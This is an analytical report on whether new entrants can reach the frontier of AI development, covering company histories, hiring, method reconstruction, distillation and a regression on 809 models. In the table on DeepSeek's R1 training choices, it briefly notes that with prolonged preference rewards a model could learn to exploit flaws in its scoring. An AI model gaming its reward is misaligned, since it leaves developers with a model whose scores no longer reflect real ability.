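In its 2025 financial year, Apple spent about $90 billion on buying back its own shares and about $13 billion on all its capital projects. Meta spent more than $13 billion on capital projects in a single quarter. According to The New York Times, Apple's data centres had about 50,000 graphics chips in early 2023, all more than five years old. John Giannandrea, who ran Apple's AI work, asked for more. Tim Cook, the chief executive, agreed to double the chip budget, but the finance chief cut the increase to less than half of what Cook had approved. Apple's AI team made up some of the difference by renting computing power from Google and Amazon.

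Apple could have moved closer to the frontier with rented chips. It trained the server model it announced in 2024 on 8,192 rented Google TPU v4 chips, which together have about as much raw computing power as the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3. But Apple had other goals, which gave it little reason to compete for the top of a benchmark index. It put much of its effort into a model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on a phone, and it designed the larger model to run on its own servers to protect users' privacy.

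Apple's best-known losses of researchers came later. In March 2025 it postponed an improved version of Siri that it had announced the year before. Ruoming Pang, who led the team behind Apple's models, left for Meta that July, reportedly for a package worth more than $200 million. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (January 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that at least four more researchers and a senior Siri executive had left within weeks. As at xAI, these departures followed a disappointing product, so they cannot have caused it. Apple could also have afforded to match Meta's offer. Pang's departure is therefore evidence of what Apple was willing to pay, but not much evidence of how many such people exist.

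Apple then turned to a competitor for help. In June 2026, it announced the models described in *Apple’s third-generation Foundation Models explained* (Mendes, 2026). Apple developed them with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini models, according to *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026). *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model and Nvidia chips. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google itself deploys, according to *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (MacDailyNews, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the two companies used Google's technology to build separate models for Apple.

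Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, calls this outsourcing and describes Apple's approach to AI as slow and cautious. For Apple's purposes, the agreement substituted for much of the research team the company lacked. But Apple still hasn't entered the frontier, because it now depends on a frontier developer instead of being one. The agreement also hasn't settled who will lead Apple's AI work. In November, AppleInsider's *Siri AI chief may step down as more Apple departures are rumored* (2026) reported that Mike Rockwell, the head of Siri AI, was considering leaving that role.

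### Amazon: its own models and Anthropic's

Amazon had chips and hired experienced people. Two months after it took on David Luan and his colleagues from Adept, it hired the three founders of the robotics company Covariant, including the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel, and about a quarter of the company's staff. It released its first Nova models in December 2024 and advertised them as at least 75% cheaper than the best comparable models on its cloud service. A second generation followed a year later.

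That same month, Amazon put its AI models, chip design and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, who had spent years running its cloud infrastructure, and Abbeel took over research on frontier models. Luan, who had joined Amazon for its compute, has since left.

Abbeel's group released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and anyone can download the weights. Amazon (2026) published these scores on coding tests:

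| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Ergo beats both closed models on DeepSWE, but that test no longer separates good models well. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 69.2 on it, two points below GPT-6 Astra. On Amazon's private coding tasks, Ergo trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points, and on the longest tasks it scores about a third as high. These gaps are credible because Amazon drew its private tasks from its own businesses, which should, if anything, favour Ergo.

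Ergo did beat GPT-5.5, from April 2026, by ten points on AI SWE, a test Amazon chose. That result would put Amazon at most about seven months behind OpenAI. But EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that on an outside ranking, the Agent Arena Index, Ergo came fourth among open models and 32nd overall.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic probably explains more of the gap than a lack of researchers does. By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and in October 2025 it opened a cluster for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. That is more than twice as many chips as Colossus 1 had, although each is weaker than an Nvidia H100. Amazon could have used such a cluster for its own models, but it rented the chips to Anthropic, in which it also held a stake.

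DeSantis still treats Amazon's models and its partners' models alike. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that, in the speech that introduced Ergo's fastest mode, he promised to optimise other models for Amazon's newest chips, whether "built by Amazon or by our partners". A company that profits from either has less reason than Meta to spend whatever it takes on its own models. But Amazon has not published how many chips its model team had, so a shortage of compute within the company could also have contributed, as could weak management before 2026.

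### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection lost nearly all its researchers at once. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both from DeepMind, started the company in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. It trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s, using about 10²⁵ operations. In March 2024, when it had around 70 employees, it released Inflection-2.5. The company reported that the model scored 85.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, less than a percentage point below GPT-4's score from a year earlier.

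Twelve days later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection turned to selling AI systems to businesses. That November, its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that the company would no longer compete to build next-generation models.

Of the companies discussed so far, Inflection fits the scarcity claim best. It still had its models and some money, but it gave up frontier work after the team left. xAI lost its founders too, but it kept many other engineers and had SpaceX's money to hire more. Still, a lack of researchers may not have been Inflection's original problem. Its main product was a free chatbot with hardly any revenue, and each new generation of models would have cost more than the last. Luan had left Adept for much the same reason.

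Microsoft then had everything a newcomer is supposed to need: Inflection's team, about two dozen people added from DeepMind by mid-2025, some of the world's largest data centres, and rights to OpenAI's technology under an agreement between the two companies. In August 2025 it released a test version of its own language model, MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100s, seven times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. The model entered LMArena's user ratings in 13th place, below models from DeepSeek and Mistral.

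One obstacle was Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Until the two companies revised it in October 2025, it barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own, and Suleyman said it also limited the size of the models Microsoft could train. He had also defended a slower course, telling CNBC in April 2025 that staying three to six months behind the frontier was cheaper than leading it. A company that believes this will not build the largest clusters for its own models, however good its researchers are.

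Microsoft formed a "superintelligence" team under Suleyman soon after the contract changed, but it kept buying from other companies. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* mentions $15 billion of new funding for Anthropic from Microsoft and Nvidia. In October 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released Copilot Fusion, a coding product that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Artificial Analysis. No Microsoft model led any of the nine tests in the index that month. But the contract changed only thirteen months ago, and Meta needed up to fifteen months after it began hiring to produce a competitive model, so Microsoft's record is weak evidence about what its present team can do.

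### Safe Superintelligence: few people and no model

Axios argued that star founders would struggle because frontier work needs massive compute, access to data and a tolerance for prolonged losses, all of which favour companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's record suggests those resources are not enough. But the two best-funded start-ups led by former OpenAI executives did seek more compute.

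Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known AI researchers, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. He had co-written the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current wave of AI. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024. It raised another $2 billion in spring 2025, including $500 million from the investment firm Greenoaks, according to The Decoder. By July 2026 its total had passed $7 billion, according to PitchBook data cited in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

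Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees at the time of the $2 billion round, according to CTech, and 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). It has raised more than $200 million per person. The company could pay for a larger team, so it has stayed small by choice. It also lost one of its three founders in mid-2025, when Gross, then chief executive, joined Meta and Sutskever took over.

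Compute was harder for SSI to get. The company had relied mainly on Google's chips, as 卜 notes in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both invested in SSI by April 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest again, reportedly $5 billion. SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

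Sutskever told Bloomberg, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", which implies that the limit was then chips rather than ideas. Nvidia said it had seen the secret research and found real progress, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the chips. Safe Superintelligence had released no notable model or paper by then, so outsiders couldn't check either statement. The company never planned to sell a series of products on the way to superintelligence, so the lack of a released model isn't evidence that it failed to build one.

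### Thinking Machines: famous founders, mid-table models

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It raised $2 billion that year at a $12 billion valuation, before it had a product. Several founders soon left. Andrew Tulloch, who had turned down Meta's first offer, joined Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

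Only six months later, in July 2026, the company released its first model, Inkling. The departures may have slowed the work, but they did not stop it. The company also gained compute during the same period. Nvidia made a new investment agreement with it in March, according to 卜, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports a Google Cloud deal worth billions of dollars.

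Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion per token, and the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Inkling's pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's. But even with $2 billion and Nvidia's help, Thinking Machines used no more compute to pretrain Inkling, its first model, than another start-up, Inflection, had used for Inflection-2 in 2023, almost three years earlier.

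The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available. It was selling customisation instead, letting clients retrain the model on their own data through a service called Tinker. Its team, which included former leaders of OpenAI, also saved work by using competitors' models. In the final phase of training, they used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, according to Axios.

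Its models then improved quickly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) presents a model, released two weeks after Inkling, that is about as good at roughly a quarter of the size. Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November and scored 31 on the index, 18 points more than Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the improvement to more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement-learning run with hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Some of the gain came from letting the model work longer. According to Artificial Analysis, it writes about four times as many tokens per task as Inkling-Small, and each task costs $1.18 instead of $0.20.

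Inkling 2 Small scored 31 points, about level with the best models from DeepSeek and Z.AI whose weights were already available, and at least 27 points behind the leader. DeepSeek had begun with recent graduates, so if famous researchers were what most newcomers lacked, Thinking Machines should have been well ahead of it. The comparison is not quite fair, because Thinking Machines is two years younger and Inkling 2 Small is not meant to be its largest model. The company's next release, on 20 November, was smaller still. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model that runs on a laptop. For now the company is competing for customers who want a cheap model they can adapt.

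### The ten companies compared

| Company | Experienced staff | Compute | Access to know-how | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes, from DeepMind and Meta | Rented; 3,000 chips for Large 3 | Founders' experience and published work | Good open models, never level with the leaders overall |
| DeepSeek | Little at first | About 10,000 chips before it started | Published work and its own experiments | Months behind in early 2025, about eight months in 2026 |
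| xAI | Yes, but all eleven co-founders left | About 220,000 chips in its first cluster | Founders' experience, then code and models they left | Led in July 2025, slumped, and came within two points in August 2026 |
| Meta | Yes, with many more from mid-2025 | Among the largest | Its own research and its recruits | Failed in April 2025, near the frontier by September 2026 |
| Apple | Some, with losses from 2025 | Modest for its wealth | Google's technology | Depends on Google |
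| Amazon | Yes, partly through acqui-hires | Very large, but shared with Anthropic | Its recruits | 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on its own coding test |
| Microsoft | Yes, from Inflection and DeepMind | Very large, but shared with OpenAI | Its recruits and rights to OpenAI's technology | Sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| Inflection | Yes, until March 2024 | 5,000 chips, with 22,000 planned | Founders' experience | Came close to GPT-4 a year late, then stopped |
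| Safe Superintelligence | Yes, about 33 people in all | Google's chips, with a tenfold increase under way | Founders' experience | No model released |
| Thinking Machines | Yes, but several founders left | Large deals, mostly recent | Founders' experience and data from open models | At least 27 points behind in November 2026 |

Eight of the ten clearly had experienced staff for at least part of the time, yet most were not at the frontier in late 2026. DeepSeek, which started with few experienced staff, did better than several that had many. Each company that came within a few months of the leaders controlled a large cluster of its own, but Amazon and Microsoft had even more chips and did not get that close. Microsoft's result is the hardest to explain by inputs, because it had all three inputs.

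These ten cases cannot show which input matters most. Three inputs that a company either has or lacks can combine in eight ways, and these companies cover only a few of them. None, for example, had an enormous cluster but no experienced researchers, so the table cannot show how far a developer could get with chips alone. The entries also hide large differences, since "Yes" covers both Safe Superintelligence's 33 people and Meta's much larger research staff.

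Companies also tend to acquire the inputs together. Investors gave Murati $2 billion because of her team's reputation, and the money helped pay for chips. Zuckerberg's chips helped him recruit researchers, who brought know-how with them. When a company with all of these succeeds, its history can't show which one it could have done without.

Another problem is that these companies are in the table because their results were already well known. Mistral and DeepSeek became famous by succeeding with small teams, and Apple's AI work drew attention largely because it disappointed. The table omits start-ups that bought chips, hired graduates and disappeared. A fairer sample would include every company that had spent, say, $100 million on language models by the end of 2023, whatever happened to it afterwards.

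The results in the table also depend on its date. In March 2026, xAI and Meta would have been listed among the failures, and Thinking Machines would have had no model to list.

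## How an entrant can get the know-how

The companies in that table got know-how from their own experiments, experienced people, published work and other developers' models. A newcomer can combine these routes. Hiring depends on the small number of people with experience, but a developer can manage with fewer of them if it reconstructs know-how from public information or uses distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs.

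### What know-how consists of

Researchers in China call a developer's know-how its "recipe". The recipe covers the size of the model, the proportions of different kinds of data, the training method and various tricks, according to the 36Kr article that 华尔街见闻 reprinted. The people who did the work also know which experiments failed and how they fixed problems. 36Kr compares them with engineers in the early semiconductor industry, who knew things about materials and manufacturing that patents could not fully record.

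DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a concrete picture of a recipe because it reports settings and failures as well as results. The core of the method is simple. The model answers each question 16 times, a program scores the answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − average of the 16 scores) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, a right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. A good programmer could implement this from the paper. But DeepSeek also had to make choices that the formula does not contain:

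| Choice | What DeepSeek did | What went wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the starting model | Used 32 billion parameters or more | Models with 7 and 16 billion repeated themselves and hardly improved |
| Limit on how far one update can change the model | Set it to 10 | A lower limit can make the model worse, a higher one can make training unstable |
| Randomness of the answers | Reduced it from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage | More randomness at that stage produced incoherent text |
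| Rewards based on preferences | Used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | With more steps, the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring |

DeepSeek also tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning and using a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, but neither worked well enough to keep. If the paper had given only the formula, other teams would have had to discover the right-hand column themselves through many training runs. When a developer publishes less than this, the knowledge stays in its internal records and its staff's memories.

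### Hiring people who know the recipe

A 36Kr article describes the competition for researchers as companies buying each other's recipes, and gives two examples. Zhou Chang, who had worked on multimodal pretraining (training models on images as well as text) at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for around 10 million yuan a year. The article credits Zhou with a quick breakthrough that became the basis of ByteDance's video model, Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked on post-training for coding agents, which was Zhipu's speciality. Cheng is named in the technical report for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

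ByteDance also hired an experienced leader for its Seed group. The group's head, Zhu Wenjia, knew search, advertising and recommendation systems but had never built a large model. In 2025 the company replaced Zhu with Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, spent eight months persuading Wu to join.

The evidence that these recruits made the difference comes from industry insiders, who know the results and may give too much credit to the best-known person involved. ByteDance also had plenty of chips for a recruit to use in applying the recipe. Cheng's move to Moonshot is closer to a newcomer's situation, but 36Kr does not report how much the move improved K3.

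A company can learn from people it does not hire. 36Kr reports that job interviews have become the most frequent source of leaks, with some candidates describing their current team's methods. The law can punish someone who takes documents, but it is much harder to stop researchers from passing on what they remember, such as the fact that a certain data mixture failed. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

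Hiring also moves know-how to the leaders. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, reportedly to rejoin OpenAI, and was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up within a year, according to Axios. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his team from Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) describes Shazeer as a co-leader of Gemini by the time he left for OpenAI in June 2026. The $2 billion did not give Google exclusive use of his knowledge, but his departure did not help entrants because he went to another leader.

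A company that loses a researcher usually keeps colleagues who know the same things. Suppose 20 people at one developer know a recipe, and two of them leave each year, each for a different company that lacks it. After three years, seven companies have the recipe, and the original developer still employs 14 of the 20.

### Reconstructing a method from public information

In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind described the system only in outline at the CASP14 conference. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that a group led from the University of Washington then built.

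The RoseTTAFold team knew five features of AlphaFold 2, including its use of attention (a mechanism that relates distant parts of a sequence) and DeepMind's training of the whole system at once, from sequence to structure. They did not know how these features fitted together, so they tried many combinations. Their first good network had two parallel tracks, one for a protein's sequence and one for a map of the distances between its parts, and it clearly beat their earlier method. Adding a third track for the positions of the protein's parts in space improved the results again.

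RoseTTAFold appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper on AlphaFold 2. It scored about 80% on a common measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. Baek and colleagues thought that hardware might explain part of the shortfall in accuracy. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained on pieces of up to 260 amino acids. DeepMind had also used days of computing for single predictions, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics chip once it had found related sequences.

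So an outline and the knowledge that something is possible can be enough to reproduce most of a result without hiring anyone from the company that achieved it first. But this laboratory had already come second to DeepMind at CASP14, and a group without that experience might have needed far longer. Protein models also took far less computation to train than language models. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

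R1, a language model, is a larger-scale case. It followed OpenAI's preview of o1 by only four months, although OpenAI had not published its method. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as much. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. The true lags are longer, because OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

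DeepSeek may not have relied on public knowledge alone. According to Just Security, White House official David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence" that it had trained on OpenAI's outputs. An experiment in the R1 paper shows that DeepSeek's method works without any examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. This does not rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's data in R1 itself.

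The next round of copying was even faster because DeepSeek had published R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the model in the months after its release. The best 32-billion-parameter model in the survey, from the developer Skywork, scored 79.7% on AIME 2024, nearly matching R1's 79.8%. Skywork had a head start because it began with a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers.

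### Distillation and what it can transfer

In the strict sense, distillation means training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next word. An outsider cannot usually see those probabilities, so it collects the larger model's answers and trains on them instead. People now call this distillation too. DeepSeek tested the outsider's version with its own model. It collected 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and trained several open models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. (Epoch AI classes this experiment as distillation in the strict sense, but the R1 paper describes ordinary training on examples.)

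| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
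| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The largest Qwen model came within eight points of R1's AIME score, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters in total. The sixth row shows the result when DeepSeek instead trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 25 points lower on AIME than the version trained on R1's answers. For a small model, training on a stronger model's answers took less compute than reinforcement learning and worked better.

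*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested some of these models and confirmed the effect. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.3% on AIME 2024, plus or minus about 6 points, compared with 20.7% for the model it started from. On the 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than R1, the two models scored 39.0% and 8.7%, so leaked questions cannot explain the improvement.

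Distillation also doesn't need much data. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1, a model that beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics after training on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning.

The gains are narrow, though. The smallest Qwen model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA, which requires knowledge of science. A thousand worked solutions can teach a model to reason at length using what it learned in pretraining, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks, so a newcomer still needs a good base model.

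### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a minimum number of exchanges for each developer. The third column converts these to tokens at Epoch AI's rate of 10,000 per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
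|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 come to about 4 billion tokens. The data it allegedly took from Claude came to less than half of that and could hardly account for much of its progress, but MiniMax allegedly took more than 30 times as much. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and the developers may also have used other companies' models.

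In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others of distilling American models since at least late 2024, partly by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from the scale of the distillation that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy. At the end of the month OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

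China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It also said that distillation was common practice and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The second argument has some support. Thinking Machines openly used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But Moonshot gives its models away, while Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the two kinds of borrowing differ legally even if they transfer similar know-how.

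The most specific dispute was over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable and built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to do the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

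The dates rule out Fable as the source of K3's basic abilities, since nobody pretrains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in two weeks. K3's developers could still have done some late post-training on Fable's answers, and they could have used older Claude models earlier. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

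Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, attributed K3's improvement to the company's own inventions, including a new optimiser and a more efficient form of attention (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised Moonshot for giving the model away, also accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the White House's claim lacked evidence.

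The best evidence from outside the dispute is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations use American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports. The review settles that this happens, but not how much it helps. In *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), one American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

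Anthropic argues that distillation at this scale itself requires advanced chips. For the copying alone, this looks doubtful. One pass over 130 billion tokens with a model of V3's size takes

6 × 37 billion × 130 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations,

which is less than 1% of V3's pretraining. Anthropic's point is stronger for developers who use Claude to write or grade tasks for reinforcement learning, because they then have to run that training themselves.

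### Can know-how make up for ten times less compute?

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether a developer could use these routes to compete with a rival that has ten times its compute. A route narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If a new algorithm makes both twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold, but if distillation makes only the smaller one four times as efficient, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold.

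Copying methods fails this test because the leaders can copy too. They read the same papers, can inspect open models in detail, and hire people from poorer developers as well as losing people to them. Copying also takes time. Even if a developer understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need to find out what works.

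Poorer developers have no clear advantage in inventing better methods either. A developer short of chips has a reason to take risks on efficient designs, but testing them takes compute, and the leaders have more compute and pay researchers more. Moonshot says its new architecture made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, but it published the design, so richer companies can adopt whatever works.

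Distillation favours the follower, since the leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI's evidence on the size of the gain is patchy. The R1 experiment implies that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. These figures are too far apart to trust either as a general estimate. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and in one comparison people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

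From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. It also cautions that distilled models can do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and that a developer that wants broad reasoning skills still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning. It adds that the leaders could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Kratsios predicted in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as the leaders get better at detecting distillation.

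Results since then fit the estimate fairly well. In July, K3 became the first open model to top a ranking for front-end programming, and Epoch AI had expected the largest savings on narrow skills of this kind. The gap across many tasks remained wide. At the end of October, the best open models were still 26 points behind Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index.

### Why the experts matter most at the start

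These routes weaken the scarcity claim but don't refute it. When a method is new, the few people who have made it work can save a developer months of failed experiments. Their pay partly reflects this head start. If rivals will reconstruct a method in six months, a company that hires someone who already knows it gains a six-month lead, which is worth most to a company with many chips.

After that, more companies learn the method each time a researcher changes employers or a paper or open model is released. 36Kr compares the method to a restaurant's best dish, which other restaurants learn to make once a star cook leaves, so no kitchen stays ahead for long. More people can reconstruct the method than the few hundred who have led a frontier project. Neither the Washington group nor DeepSeek had such leaders when it began, although both had very able researchers and enough hardware to experiment.

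A shortage of people who know the latest recipe mostly just delays a developer that wants to come close to the frontier once. Staying close is harder because the recipe keeps changing. The leaders learn new things from experiments on their largest clusters, and for a while only the people who ran those experiments know the results. A developer that relies on copying has to wait for each new method to leak, appear in a paper or show up in a model it can query. To overtake the leaders, it would have to find something they don't know, which takes experimental compute of its own.

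## What statistics on 809 models say about compute and company know-how

Ten company histories can't separate the effect of compute from that of know-how, because most of the companies acquired both at once. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate them with statistics on 809 models. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, but they also find that some developers use compute many times more efficiently than others. In December 2026 Anthropic gave nearly the opposite account of its own models, crediting better methods for most of the recent progress. Much of the disagreement arises because the two accounts cover different periods and different kinds of model. The 80–90% figure also depends on uncertain data for a few very large models.

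### The data

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are from a public leaderboard where the company Hugging Face tested models with downloadable weights. The three MIT researchers added closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from other sources. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with up to ten answer options per question, and corrected the scores for guessing. With ten options, a raw score of 55% becomes a normalized score of 50%.

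Training compute was calculated as six operations per parameter per token. For 16 models, the parameter and token counts came from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates figures developers keep secret. The sample contains far fewer than 809 separate training efforts. About 770 of the leaderboard's models derive from 211 base models, because anyone can download a model such as Llama and adjust it. Each adjusted version appears in the data with the compute of its base model.

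### The regression

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes when the others stay the same. Mertens and colleagues used this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

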